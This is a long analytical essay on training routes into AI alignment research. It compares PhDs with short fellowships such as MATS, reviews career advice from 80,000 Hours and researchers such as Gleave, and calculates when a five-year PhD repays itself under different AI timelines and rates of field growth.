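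Each explanation is probably true of some people. Clay's counts can't separate the two, because they don't show whether anyone who did a second fellowship had first looked for a job. Fellowship organisers could find out by asking each applicant whether they had a job offer and what they would do if rejected. They would also need to wait, because some people in the data were still in their first fellowship.

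A second fellowship adds only a few months, so a fellow who does two can still start a job years before someone who begins a PhD instead. The bigger drawback is that it takes up a mentor and a place that could have gone to a newcomer. Clay's rough estimate that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety suggests that most do eventually find work in the field, although he had no formal definition of such work and said he had been "eyeballing it a bit".

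### Short training in 2026

MATS is now much larger than either of the PhD fellowships ever was. It accepted about 120 (5.5%) of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort. Kidd had earlier put the acceptance rate at around 15%. According to MATS, the summer fellows worked for twelve weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. The current cohort runs for ten weeks, until 4 December. It is the first to start in autumn, because MATS has moved from two cohorts a year to three.

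MATS pays well by student standards. It offers $6,400 a month to the cohort that starts in January 2027, equivalent to almost $77,000 a year and nearly twice the Open Philanthropy fellows' $40,000. Even the $4,800 a month that MATS paid in summer 2023 was more than some participants needed, since 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay.

Other programmes have also grown. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows and names employers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. But it lists only selected alumni, so readers can't tell how many fellows found this kind of work.

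Companies also train people themselves. In 2019 OpenAI ran a six-month programme in general AI research for people moving from fields such as genetics and physics, and gave priority to those who could join the company afterwards. Anthropic started a fellowship specifically for safety research, and its first cohort, in 2025, also lasted six months. Working with someone for six months helps a company decide whether to hire them, which should shorten the wait for a first job, at least at that company.

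MATS similarly introduces its fellows to employers, since its mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the Future of Life Institute's pay pledge discourages its PhD fellows from joining those companies. A student who wants to work on a company's safety team now has a strong reason to prefer MATS, the shorter programme.

Months-long programmes have largely replaced the multi-year fellowships, measured by the number of people they train. The two PhD fellowships selected 14 new students in 2022, and the one that remains selected three for 2026. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would total 360 people a year, though some now work on governance, biosecurity or founding organisations.

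The change is much smaller when measured in training time. If each of the 14 students in the class of 2022 had four years of support, they received 56 years of training in total. Three MATS cohorts of 120 people each, training for ten to twelve weeks, provide about 70 to 80 years. Fellows can also apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts have succeeded, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Someone who takes the full extension trains for more than 14 months in total.

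People have also continued to do PhDs. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 48% of participants were studying for a degree, and MATS found that 24% might otherwise have been doing alignment research on their own. Three months with a MATS mentor can give PhD students guidance they lack if their supervisor knows little about alignment. One alumnus returned to Imperial College London and tried to turn a MATS idea into a PhD project. Another reported some friction with a supervisor after taking time away to work on something unrelated to the PhD.

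The number of mentors has grown faster than one would expect given how long it takes to become a professor. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 participants in winter 2023–24 and about 100 for 120 in summer 2026. Many of the new mentors work at companies and institutes, and they can supervise a fellow for twelve weeks without committing to six years.

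## What did career advisers say about a PhD, and does it make better alignment researchers?

In 2022, a newcomer to alignment could spend nearly six years on an American PhD or try to reach a safety job in about two. Since 2018, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had recommended a PhD to people who wanted to lead research, and a few months of retraining to programmers who wanted to help carry it out. Some programmers had already retrained successfully, while the evidence for the PhD came mostly from people who had done one.

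### From one route to two

*Machine Learning PhDs* (Batty, June 2017) reviewed the degree for 80,000 Hours. Batty spoke to current students and to several people who had done a PhD, including research scientists at DeepMind. They could tell him what a PhD was like, but not what they would have achieved without one.

80,000 Hours has since edited the review, so some of its advice may be more recent. In the current version, the charity recommends machine learning as one of the best PhD subjects for someone with a quantitative background who wants to do good. It says that researchers need a PhD in both universities and companies, but that for most other jobs in industry, even at Google, a master's is enough and a PhD probably isn't worth the time.

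*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, March 2018) is an interview with a member of DeepMind's small safety team. Leike recommended a degree in computer science and mathematics, then a published paper, then a PhD with a supervisor who had plenty of time. He said that employers usually required a PhD for research jobs, and that DeepMind could not find enough people with one who wanted to work on safety.

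But he also said that research engineers, who build and run the experiments, did not strictly need a PhD. Some people got similar experience from a company training programme such as Google Brain's residency, and others left a PhD halfway through for a job in industry. He cared more about the skills people usually learn during a PhD than about the degree.

Leike thought students should first learn to do ordinary machine learning research and could turn to alignment once they felt confident of their skills, perhaps in the later years of the PhD. In his experience, people were too eager to start on safety, and those who tried to do independent research early were mostly unsuccessful. Dewey's plan at Open Philanthropy was quite different, because it counted on students to have good ideas about alignment while they trained. If students across the field followed Leike's advice, they would produce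 little alignment research in the first half of their degrees.

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview published that November, covered the faster route, which Robert Wiblin introduced as a way to "sidestep doing a PhD". Both guests had left PhD programmes. Daniel Ziegler went on leave from Stanford after two weeks, partly because he had no research plan of his own that he thought would make a difference. He later spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI and joined its safety team. Catherine Olsson left a neuroscience PhD at New York University after three years because she found the work solitary and slow. She became a software engineer at OpenAI and then moved to Google Brain.

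Olsson also wrote a guide for people who wanted to do the same, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). Readers needed a bachelor's degree or similar experience, and enough programming skill to pass a Google interview. Some safety teams would take engineers who knew no machine learning. For the other jobs, she expected readers to need at least 200 hours of practice (five weeks of full-time work). She advised them to choose a few well-known algorithms, write their own versions and fix them until they worked. Ziegler and a housemate had read 20 to 30 papers and spent between two and ten days on each algorithm.

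The guide came out about two months after the student in our example began her PhD. But Olsson did not give up on doctoral training. By 2020 she was working at Open Philanthropy and helping to investigate its grants to PhD fellows.

Ziegler's story makes the fast route look easier than it was for most programmers. Stanford had admitted him because of his good undergraduate research in another part of computer science, so he would probably have done well on either route. A year later, Bye (2019), in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*, reported similar advice from Carey, who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours. Carey thought that a job as a research engineer on a safety team was often a realistic goal for a software engineer. For example, he thought someone with an interest in AI and a couple of years as an engineer at Google would have a fair chance at a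 top company, though few programmers have worked at Google.

### Contributors and research leads

Later versions of the advice kept both routes. The *AI safety researcher career review*, which 80,000 Hours wrote after Olsson had moved to Anthropic, described the first step as "usually" a machine learning PhD at a good university. Academic centres and DeepMind, which had a large share of the best positions, would probably require one for research jobs. Engineers could take a master's degree or train in industry instead.

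The review profiled three people as examples. Olsson and Ziegler had left their PhDs, and Chris Olah, one of the young researchers who had influenced Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, had no undergraduate degree. The charity may have chosen them because their stories were unusual, but a reader could reasonably have wondered why none of them had completed a PhD, the usual first step. One reader commented that a PhD might now matter less, citing a newer interview with Leike, and suggested saying more about what people give up by starting one when AI might arrive soon.

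Around 2023, 80,000 Hours rewrote its advice in *AI safety technical research*, which addresses future research contributors and future research leads separately. It said that strong software engineers could apply for contributor jobs at once, and that people who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme would be on track to become research leads. The staff thought that leads probably had more impact in general, but that it mattered more whether the job suited the person.

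The route to research lead also starts well before the PhD. The staff estimated that an applicant to one of the top 20 programmes would probably need two papers, a workshop paper as main author and a major conference paper as third author. An undergraduate who discovers alignment in her final year may need another year or two to produce them. However, the staff had seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year.

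Benjamin Todd brought the advice up to date in 2026 with a complete rewrite of the charity's career book. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* gives its release date as 26 May. Qureshi (2026) had interviewed him on 7 May about what readers should do when nobody knows how long they have. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Todd describes three timelines:

- Companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and perhaps general-purpose AI between 2028 and 2030.
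- Shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- The current methods stop improving fairly soon, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

Slower timelines give people more reason to spend years building skills. Todd thought younger people should mostly plan for the middle timeline, because a new undergraduate can do very little about AI that arrives before she graduates. Someone with an established career could concentrate on the first.

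He also gave a plan for entering the field within months, which is to take a crash course, talk to people at organisations one might join, apply for as many jobs and fellowships as possible and, if there is time, do a project to show employers. Someone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another job before trying again. None of these steps requires a doctorate, but the plan also covers work in policy, communications and operations, where few people would expect one.

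Advisers therefore did not recommend graduate school to everyone, at least from 2018. But their advice to people who wanted to lead research hardly changed between 2017 and 2023, even though forecast AI timelines had become much shorter.

### What a PhD is supposed to teach

The most detailed defence of the degree is *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan. The post mainly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, the Open Philanthropy fellow who co-founded FAR AI. He does not recommend a PhD to most people in the field. Someone who wants to be an excellent contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, operations or project management. His argument is about research leads, who come up with ideas, decide which are worth testing and work out how to respond to the results.

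Gleave thinks people learn this mainly by having many ideas and finding out which were good. Testing one idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone might get two answers a year. An experienced researcher can often tell much sooner whether an idea is promising. A student who brings her supervisor a new idea every week could get about 50 opinions a year, with reasons. Gleave also advises her to try to predict what other professors and senior students will think. In time she will start to disagree with her supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that she is becoming a research lead.

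Gleave's second argument is that a PhD gives students freedom. They have funding for three to five years and, if their supervisors let them, can work on almost anything. He thinks this is long enough to try at least two ambitious research programmes. At companies, managers often choose the research agenda, so engineers get little practice at choosing one. Many alignment non-profits also set their agendas in advance, and their staff are often too junior to be good mentors. Independent researchers have plenty of freedom but rarely have a regular mentor. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with one every two weeks.

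This is a plausible account of how people acquire what researchers call taste, the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. But the 50 opinions are only as good as the judgement of the person giving them, so a student whose supervisor has poor judgement may learn to predict bad opinions. Gleave accepts this, and thinks the choice of university and supervisor matters enormously.

He expects a PhD to teach students to predict whether a project will work, but to do very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. This is a more damaging concession, because a research lead in alignment needs both skills. Students have to learn the second one elsewhere, for example from classmates who care about alignment, at safety conferences or during an internship with a safety team.

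One commenter, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, doubted that it teaches even that. The commenter estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes, which would be at most about three weeks of a 5.7-year degree. This is one person's impression of a different subject, and weekly meetings with a supervisor could easily take more time than that. But students in some laboratories certainly spend years on other people's ideas.

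### The case against, and the replies

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is a collection of warnings by someone who started and then left a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. The author is less confident that the warnings apply in other countries.

One drawback of a PhD is that students can't do some of the most relevant research. Universities have much less computing power than AI companies, and the companies don't let outsiders see inside their best models. A reply in the comments below the post described this as a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but someone with a bigger budget then has to like the idea enough to test it on a large one. Interpretability, benchmarks and theory are less affected. Still, the person who wrote the reply had regularly dropped ideas for lack of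 computing power. Students can sometimes get around this by working with a company, as Ethan Perez did with DeepMind during his PhD.

The author also complains that students work alone and wait too long for feedback. They may see their supervisor only once a week and wait months or years to find out whether a project has succeeded. Employees usually have more contact with their managers and a team to learn from.

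Gleave treats the same weekly meeting as a reason to do a PhD. He and the author disagree less than it seems, because Gleave gives the meetings most weight when comparing a student with someone working alone, while the author compares her with an employee on a good team. Gleave's comparison is more relevant to someone with no job offer, and the author's to someone with a good one. But more feedback on how to carry out a manager's project does not necessarily help someone learn to choose their own.

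A third complaint is about incentives. According to the author, academics often ask first whether a project will make a popular paper, and most papers change nothing outside universities. People inside a company hear which safety problems are urgent and can put their solutions straight into use. Gleave replies that the pressure to publish teaches students to write for the wider field, so that more than a few colleagues and forum readers notice their work. But he agrees that academic incentives mostly have little to do with real-world impact. The author accepts that fundamental research should not need immediate uses. The complaint is therefore most serious for students who want to fix problems in current models, because they would have to guess from outside the companies what those problems are.

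A commenter on Gleave's post argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD without an honest and careful supervisor. Gleave agreed that applicants should question a supervisor's current students and avoid bad laboratories. But he thought even an ordinary PhD teaches basic habits, such as comparing a new method with a simple existing one, repeating an experiment from several random starting points and reporting how uncertain the result is. He often found these habits missing from work by people who had neither done a PhD nor had close guidance from an experienced researcher.

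That is the most concrete benefit anyone in the debate has described, and comparing papers could test it. But Gleave's description of people who lack these habits suggests that they can learn them through close guidance, without a degree. The habits also don't sound like they take five years to learn.

Both sides agree that a PhD is often bad for students' mental health, and 80,000 Hours lists this as a downside in its review. Gleave thinks that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits may do just as badly, because open-ended research is hard on people wherever they do it. More structured jobs are often better. He enjoyed his PhD, and advises people to try academic research and talk to current students before deciding. Neither his post nor the other one includes figures for comparing the routes.

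PhD students' freedom to choose their research is also less certain than Gleave's argument suggests, because some professors recruit students for a particular project and others reject most of their students' ideas. The usual advice is to find out how much freedom a professor allows before accepting an offer. Open Philanthropy's fellows were better protected because they could take their funding to another supervisor.

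*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also gives a good argument for doing one. If someone interested in alignment turns down a PhD place, it may go to a student with no interest in it, whereas a safety organisation that rejects one applicant will usually hire another who also wants to work on safety. Taking the place can therefore add a researcher to the field even if the PhD teaches no more than a job would. The argument is strongest for ordinary machine learning groups, because in a group that specialises in alignment, the next student on the list would probably have worked on it too.

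### Applying first and deciding later

Bilal Chughtai took a position between the two in late 2024. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, he addressed people who had just finished a programme such as MATS and did not know what to do next. He argued that they should consider applying, not that they should do a PhD. Universities wanted applications in December for courses that began the following September. Applicants could spend most of a year looking for jobs and decline a PhD offer if something better came along. Those who missed the deadline would have to wait until 2026 to start.

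Chughtai estimated that an application round takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, and that most universities charge about $80 to apply. He had applied the year before while unsure whether he wanted a PhD, and received several good offers. He grew keener over the following months but still hadn't made a final decision to go. For an unemployed graduate of a short programme, a few weeks is not long to spend on getting that option. But good offers are hard to get, and one commenter put the acceptance rate at Britain's specialist doctoral training centres at about 10%.

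He also argued that students are free to leave once they have started. This is true, but the option is worth less to students who would find it hard to leave. Ziegler lost only two weeks at Stanford, which allowed him to take leave. Olsson wanted to go after two years, but New York University was less flexible about leave and she spent a third year trying to make the PhD work. Chughtai warns that leaving might upset a supervisor and make life harder for other safety researchers. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that many students who ought to leave stay on because leaving feels like failure.

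80,000 Hours warns in its PhD review that anyone who drops out loses most of the value of the degree. That is a serious risk for a student who wants to be a professor, since universities require a doctorate. Dropping out matters much less for someone who wants to work at an AI company. Collin Burns, for example, left Berkeley without finishing and was soon leading a study at OpenAI.

Chughtai's argument therefore supports applying for a PhD more strongly than enrolling in one. He takes no firm position on the harder question of what someone with a good job offer should do.

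### What employers ask for

Employers have some evidence, because they see the work of the people they hire. The examples below come from their staff or from hiring advice that 80,000 Hours collected.

| Employer and job | What it asked for | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, research scientist | Usually a PhD or equivalent experience | Leike, 2018 |
| DeepMind, research engineer | Ability to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours | 80,000 Hours, about 2023 |
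| OpenAI safety team, software engineer | No machine learning experience needed | Ziegler, 2018 |
| Anthropic, software engineer | Ability to add a complex feature to a major software library, or fix a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks | 80,000 Hours, about 2023 |
| Alignment Research Center, theoretical researcher | No research background needed, but creativity, mathematical skill and serious thought about alignment | 80,000 Hours, about 2023 |

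For four of the five jobs, the employer looked directly for the skills it wanted. Even the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does highly mathematical work, was open to people who had never done research. According to commenters on Gleave's post, OpenAI and Anthropic often took people with only an undergraduate degree and gave at least some of them research guidance. One commenter had joined OpenAI with no degree, after publishing papers without much help, and had spent a lot of time there on their own research questions. They warned against generalising from such an unusual case, but it does show that some companies allow the freedom that Gleave expects engineers to lack.

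DeepMind's PhD requirement for research scientists is the best evidence here in favour of the degree. The company may have found that the training makes people better researchers, but it may also have been using universities to sort applicants, since anyone with a PhD from a strong department has already beaten a lot of competition. Commenters thought DeepMind was relaxing the rule, which would make sense if it had found other ways to recognise good researchers.

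Employers' accounts of what they lack have also changed. In 2018, Leike said the shortage was worst for people with machine learning PhDs. The 2023 rewrite mentions a shortage of managers, which made it hard for newcomers to get jobs. By 2026, Todd reported that many organisations in the charity's surveys named operations staff, such as people to run hiring and accounts, as their biggest shortage. He also mentioned a shortage in communications, and said more technical researchers would still be great. He gave no numbers, and the surveys covered organisations in general rather than research teams. On this evidence, research leads are still useful, but the shortage of managers and office staff may make it hard to employ many more of them.

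### Do research leads have PhDs because they need them?

The 2023 rewrite of 80,000 Hours' article said that the "vast majority" of research leads have a PhD. Gleave had the same impression of leads at AI companies. Neither gave a figure, and the two claims are not fully independent, because Gleave was one of three people who reviewed the article.

Some well-known alignment researchers don't have a PhD. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that the leaders of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Evan Hubinger, who leads another team at Anthropic, doesn't have a PhD either. These three cases show that a PhD isn't necessary, but not how often other routes succeed.

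Even an exact count of research leads with and without PhDs would not show whether the degree helps people become leads, because it would leave out those who tried and failed. Suppose that 500 people set out to become research leads, of whom 400 do a PhD and 100 do not. If a fifth of each group succeeds, 80 of the 100 leads will have PhDs, even though the degree made no difference to anyone's chances.

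Most people who lead teams now entered the field years ago, when there were fewer programmes like MATS and a PhD was the obvious way to learn research. In the 2024 MATS survey, only 20% of the alumni who replied had a PhD, though many others were studying for one. If the share of leads with doctorates falls over the next few years as these alumni become more senior, the earlier figure will have reflected the routes open at the time.

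PhD programmes also select their students. Gleave noticed that most students with poor supervisors seemed to become good researchers anyway, and acknowledged that the admission process might explain much of this. If so, it could also explain part of the success of students with good supervisors.

### How useful are students before and after they graduate?

The value of a PhD to the field depends on how much useful research a student does before graduating and how much better a researcher she is afterwards, both compared with taking a job instead.

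There is some good evidence that students can do useful research during a PhD. Within about two years of starting, several Open Philanthropy fellows had done work that other researchers used. But Open Philanthropy had picked them from hundreds of applicants, so an average student will probably do less.

The amount of time students spend on alignment also varies. American students take classes in their first two years. If classes take up half of that time and a student works on alignment for the rest of a 5.7-year degree, she spends 4.7 years on it, or 82% of the total. If she follows Leike's advice and switches to alignment at the start of her fourth year, she spends 2.7 years on it, or 47%. If her supervisor never lets her switch, she does no alignment work until she graduates. A commenter on Gleave's post made the same point, saying that counting the whole degree as lost time applies mostly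 to people who study something else.

The time a PhD student spends is only a rough guide to how much she achieves. An engineer on a good safety team can contribute within months, because somebody else has already chosen a promising question. Ziegler, for example, described his job at OpenAI as building and testing researchers' ideas for training AI systems to do what people want. A student may need a year to find her own question, and it may turn out to be a bad one, but occasionally it will be one that nobody at a company would have tried. Olsson thought some problems were ready for engineers, while others still needed researchers to work out how to approach them. Students have the most to offer on the second kind, but their progress on these is also the hardest to measure.

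There is much less evidence about how much better people are after a PhD. One commenter on Gleave's post suggested that the degree might triple the quality of someone's research, which could justify spending half their remaining time on it. The commenter thought this was plausible because a few researchers produce far more than the rest, but had not measured the gain. Another guessed that five years as a research engineer would teach someone as much about research as most PhDs, or slightly more. If that is right, PhD graduates have no advantage over people who went straight to work. Todd suggested that someone who spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times more able to help than a new graduate, but that is a guess about influence in a different career.

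MATS could produce a better estimate, because some of its alumni take jobs and others return to university. It could follow alumni who had both a job offer and a PhD offer, and six years later ask experienced researchers to judge their best work without knowing which route they took. The groups would be small and people would still have chosen their own route, but admission to a good PhD programme could not explain any difference, since everyone compared would have been admitted to one.

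For now, the most believable benefit of a PhD is the one Gleave describes, several years of regular criticism from someone with excellent judgement. Some students get this and others hardly see their supervisors, so an estimate of the average benefit would be of limited use to someone choosing between two offers. It would be more useful to a funder, who has to decide how many years of training to pay for before knowing how good each student's supervision will be.

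## When does a five-year delay repay itself?

The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less time a PhD graduate has to make up for the research she could have done in a job instead. A short calculation shows that a fairly modest improvement in her research ability would be enough, unless AI is very close or the field is growing fast.

### The calculation

Suppose two people want to work on alignment, and both would retire in 35 years. One takes a job at once and produces one unit of useful research a year. The other spends five years on a PhD first. Their research counts only if they do it before transformative AI arrives, and the chance of it arriving is the same each year until it does.

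To get the expected total for the person with the job, we multiply each year's unit by the chance that AI has not yet arrived, then add up the 35 years. We do the same for the PhD student, except that each year of her degree is worth p units and each later year is worth m. A p of 0 means she does nothing useful until she graduates, and a p of 0.5 means she is half as useful during the PhD as the person with the job. The break-even multiplier is the value of m that makes the two totals equal.

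If AI never arrived, he would work for 35 years and she would work for 30 after her degree. To match his total, each of her years would have to be worth 35/30, or about 1.17 units. With p at 0.5, she would need only 1.08. So even with no deadline, she would have to be slightly more productive each year to make up for a five-year delay.

To include the deadline, let r be the constant yearly rate at which AI arrives. The chance that it has not arrived after t years is exp(−rt), and a median of T years means that r = 0.693/T. Two of these chances matter here:

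s = exp(−5r), the chance that AI has not arrived when the PhD ends

S = exp(−35r), the chance that it has not arrived by retirement

The useful time that falls within the first five years is then proportional to 1 − s, and the useful time between graduation and retirement to s − S. The two people's totals are equal when

1 − S = p(1 − s) + m(s − S)

which gives

m = (1 − S − p(1 − s)) / (s − S)

For a median of ten years, s is 0.707 and S is 0.088. With p at 0, m is 0.912/0.619, or 1.47.

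| Even chance of transformative AI within | Break-even m if p = 0 | Break-even m if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 10 years | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| 5 years | 2.02 | 1.51 |
| 2 years | 5.66 | 3.33 |

The break-even multiplier rises slowly at first and then very quickly as the median gets shorter. With a two-year median, there is only an 18% chance that she graduates before AI arrives, so her few remaining years have to be worth a great deal.

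We can also run the calculation backwards and ask how short the median can be before training stops being worthwhile.

| A trained year is worth | Shortest median if p = 0 | Shortest median if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 untrained years | 65 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 untrained years | 9.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 2 untrained years | 5.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 3 untrained years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

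Nobody has measured m, and informed guesses range from no improvement to a tripling. A PhD is worth recommending on almost any forecast if the tripling is right, but only to students who lose nothing during the degree if a job teaches just as much.

Some students lose very little useful time. If classes take half of a student's first two years, and the rest of her time is as useful as an employee's, the break-even multiplier is only 1.10 at a ten-year median and 2.4 at a two-year median.

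The length of the degree matters too. With p at 0 and a five-year median, a 5.7-year American PhD has to make someone 2.22 times as useful to repay itself, but a 3.5-year British one only 1.63 times. With a two-year median, the figures are 7.21 and 3.36. The British advantage shrinks for a student who needs a master's degree first.

### What the funders' forecasts implied

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A 10% chance, with a constant annual probability, implies a median arrival time of about 130 years. The break-even multiplier is then 1.18 if p is 0 and 1.09 if p is 0.5, almost the same as if transformative AI never arrived. A 30% chance would raise these multipliers only to 1.23 and 1.11.

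But Dewey said he was choosing grants for how useful they would be if AGI arrived within about 20 years, which makes the test harder. If AGI is certain to arrive within that window and every date is equally likely, there are ten years left on average. Of these, 4.4 fall during a PhD that starts now and 5.6 fall after it, so the break-even multiplier is 1.78 with p at 0 and 1.39 with p at 0.5. A good PhD might well achieve that, but it is a much bigger improvement than 1.18, and it is what a PhD needed to break even under Open Philanthropy's own criterion.

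Later forecast revisions changed the break-even multiplier only a little. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, which was then 18 years away. With p at 0, the break-even multiplier for that median is 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the 30-year median she held in 2020.

A master's student at the University of Amsterdam described much the same situation in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* The student had planned to do a PhD, but after recent progress in AI saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years and was considering becoming an engineer instead. For a PhD of four to five years, the break-even multiplier is between 1.27 and 1.35 if the student does nothing useful during it, so the change in forecast was a weak reason to abandon the plan. The student also asked whether engineers or researchers would be more valuable in the last years before human-level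 AI. The calculation doesn't account for that difference, which could matter more.

### When the rate is not constant

Real forecasts rarely have a constant rate. Someone certain that AI will arrive in exactly ten years would have five years left after a PhD, so with p at 0 the break-even multiplier would be 2 instead of 1.47. The constant rate gives a lower figure because it includes a real chance that AI will take 20 or 30 years, which would leave plenty of time to use the training.

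Lawsen (2023), an adviser at 80,000 Hours giving his own opinion, did a simpler version of the calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He used a forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, with a median of July 2027 for AGI. The forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that some system already met the definition. Excluding that 9%, the chance of having any time left after a six-year delay was 41/91, or 45%. He concluded that the delay would be worthwhile if it made someone's work a bit more than twice as valuable.

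This probably overstates the loss from waiting. The same forecast gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050, so if it had not arrived by 2029, many years would probably be left. If we draw a smooth curve through the probabilities Lawsen quoted and assume a 35-year career, the break-even multiplier is about 1.7 instead of 2.2. Lawsen thought that nobody could forecast AGI as precisely as the Metaculus figures suggested, and that people should spread their probabilities more widely.

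His objection to treating a PhD as pure delay is more important. He compares a PhD to an entry-level research job, where new employees also have a lot to learn, though he accepts that the first year or two of an American PhD can be much more like school. If a student's first five years in a job would be worth half as much as her later ones, and her PhD years would be worth the same as those first five, she loses nothing by doing the PhD, even if AI arrives in two years. Any improvement in her work afterwards is a gain.

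### A growing field makes early work worth more

Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours co-founder, replied under Lawsen's post that this kind of calculation leaves out a reason for urgency, because it treats a year of work before AGI as equally valuable whenever someone does it. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year, and would still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger came. He estimated that a year of work now, particularly work that helps the community grow, could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years' time.

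Annual growth of 10% to 20% compounds to a factor of between 2.6 and 6.2 over ten years, so the top of Todd's range depends on growth staying faster than that for a while. Todd also pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year won't get nearly as far as ten people working for ten years.

We can include growth by adding the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor to r. Growth of 15%, the middle of Todd's range for the later years, adds 0.14. For a ten-year median, r without growth is 0.07, so growth reduces the value of waiting twice as fast as the risk that AI arrives does.

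| Even chance of AI within | 15% growth, p = 0 | 15% growth, p = 0.5 | 21% growth, p = 0 | 21% growth, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 2.27 | 1.63 | 2.91 | 1.96 |
| 10 years | 2.85 | 1.92 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 years | 4.02 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 3.09 |
| 2 years | 11.38 | 6.19 | 14.67 | 7.84 |

Growth of 15% in the field weakens the case for training more than moving the median from 30 years to ten. Even on Karnofsky's minimum forecast, with p at 0, that growth raises the break-even multiplier from 1.18 to 2.08. A funder in 2016 could therefore have doubted the value of long training because the field was so small and likely to grow, even without expecting AI soon.

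*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the reason for using a logarithm. It argues that when nobody knows a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An extra researcher-year is worth about 1/x, where x is all the work done before the solution is needed.

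This gives a reason to work early only because the date of AI's arrival is uncertain. If the date were known, x would be the same whichever year someone contributed. But early work also counts if AI arrives early, when x is small and each extra year of work is worth most. If the total amount of work grows at a rate g, averaging over possible arrival dates makes the value of work done at time t proportional to exp(−(r + g)t), so adding g to r is exactly right under these assumptions.

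Cotton-Barratt also considered the case where work attracts more work, so that someone who makes the field 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger from then on. The value of working at different times then follows the same formula, because one person makes up a larger share of a smaller field.

### How fast is the field growing?

According to the 2025 tally, safety organisations had about 600 full-time technical researchers, and that number had grown by 21% a year since 2010. The same author had counted about 300 in 2022, which implies growth of 26% a year since then. Starting from Todd's estimate of 30 people in 2017 gives 45% a year. The tally leaves out many people who work on safety in universities and at companies that don't specialise in it, so 600 is probably too low, but the growth rate could be too high or too low.

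In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated AI companies' staffing and suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, so the field is still small enough for one more good researcher to matter.

Growth in the total number of researchers is also an imperfect measure. If newcomers mostly work on fashionable topics, few will join someone on a neglected topic, so her later work keeps more of its value. And a field can't keep growing at 45% a year for long, since ten years of it would turn 600 researchers into nearly 25,000.

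The biggest doubt is whether growth makes experienced people less valuable. Lawsen replied to Todd that research leads may become more useful as the field grows, because most newcomers are junior and need direction.

With a ten-year median, p at 0 and growth of 15%, a trained year must be worth 2.85 untrained ones if growth reduces everyone's value equally. If growth reduces only the contributor's value, a lead's year has to be worth only 0.54 of a contributor's year today. Neither extreme is likely, but the large difference between them means that, in a growing field, a PhD looks poor if it produces another contributor and may look excellent if it produces a good supervisor.

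### Ord's reasons for waiting

In July 2014, Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* set out the arguments for doing research earlier and for doing it later. Ord gave one main reason to do it later, which he called nearsightedness. People can see what would help more clearly when a danger is closer. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may discover that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have solved it anyway, or that better tools have since made it easy.

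He also gave several reasons to do some things early. People heading in the wrong direction lose less if they change course soon. Education belongs early in a career because that leaves more time to use it, and persuading others to join helps most while a movement is small. Research whose stages must happen in order may also need an early start, though he was least sure about this.

Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on changing course, improving their skills and growing the movement, and leave more of the research on particular risks until later. He thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while an early effort to grow the movement could be worth ten times as much as a later one. This is a good case for starting a PhD in 2014, because the student would acquire lasting skills while the research questions were unclear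 and do most of her research when they were clearer.

Nearsightedness can offset much of the loss from delay. If research done in 30 years were worth ten times as much as the same research done now, and the value grew at a constant rate in between, that rate would be about 8% a year. With a ten-year median and p at 0, this would lower the break-even multiplier from 1.47 to 1.15, or from 2.85 to 1.96 if the field were also growing by 15% a year.

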